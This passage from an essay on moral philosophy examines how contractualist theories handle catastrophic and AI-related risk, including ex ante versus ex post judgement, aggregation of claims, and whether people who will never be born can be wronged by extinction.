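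This reasoning supports a good deal of work on AI catastrophe. At $14.2 million a life, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is worth about $14,200 to each person. A government could therefore justify to each taxpayer a safety programme costing $5,000 per person, at least if poorer people paid less. The difficulty arises only when the burden falls on someone with much more at stake, such as the person facing a 50% chance of death. Frick thinks there is more to morality than claims, so saving a large enough number of lives could still take priority in that case. But he then needs a way to weigh the number of lives against the strength of each claim, which the claims account was meant to avoid.

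Judging in advance faces other objections. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that it has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge after the event. For example, a rule that lets hospitals kill one patient at random whenever the organs would save five could improve everyone's chances of survival, but it would still be monstrous. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that judging in advance can't explain why victims of a risky but useful practice deserve compensation. If self-driving cars improved everyone's prospects in advance, a pedestrian injured by one would seem to have no complaint.

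Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, a person who spends years in danger has some complaint even if the catastrophe never comes. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discounts claims only for objective risk, where the outcome is really open, and not for people's ignorance of an outcome that is already settled. Suppose a released program already contains a fault that is bound to stop 100 particular people's benefits, though nobody knows whose. Each of those 100 would have a full claim, because only the officials' ignorance makes the harm look like a matter of chance.

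Barbara Fried doubts that any such repair can succeed. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), she concludes that many contractualist principles amount to adding up people's claims, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a similar dilemma. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy is hard to justify, but if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

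The dilemma is serious, but the account keeps some independent force where risks are very unequal. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a familiar conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. If a million people each face a 0.1% risk from an AI system and a thousand others each face a 20% risk, the larger group will suffer 1,000 deaths on average and the smaller group 200. Someone could understand these figures and still want to help the thousand first. John finds that judging in advance fits most people's intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

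### People who will never be born

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Longtermists consider this the largest loss, but contractualists have trouble counting it because their theory requires a person with a complaint. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that someone who is never born cannot object. On her view, extinction can be wrong only because of what it does to people who exist, through early death, physical suffering, or despair at having no future. If everybody freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged.

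Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the assumption about merely possible people that Finneron-Burns and Frick share. Whether that assumption holds greatly affects how much worse extinction is than near-extinction. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was far greater than the difference between killing 99% and killing nobody. But if only existing people have claims, killing the last 1% adds 80 million deaths to about 7.9 billion. On that view, an AI takeover that killed everyone would still be an atrocity of unmatched scale, but the trillions of lives in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates would not count.

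Curran reaches a similar result in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* (2025), where she argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. She grants future people the same kind of claims as the living, but finds them very weak because people today can rarely change the distant future with much certainty. A high risk doesn't make these claims strong if nobody can reduce it by much.

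That argument has less force against risks in the next few years, when most of the potential victims are already alive and today's decisions may have larger effects. Curran also allows two exceptions for the distant future. Some actions, such as leaving money in trust, can affect it quite reliably. And if future people are likely to be very badly off, for example under a lasting dictatorship that depends on AI surveillance, giving priority to the worse off might add weight to even a small improvement in their prospects, though she leaves open how much.
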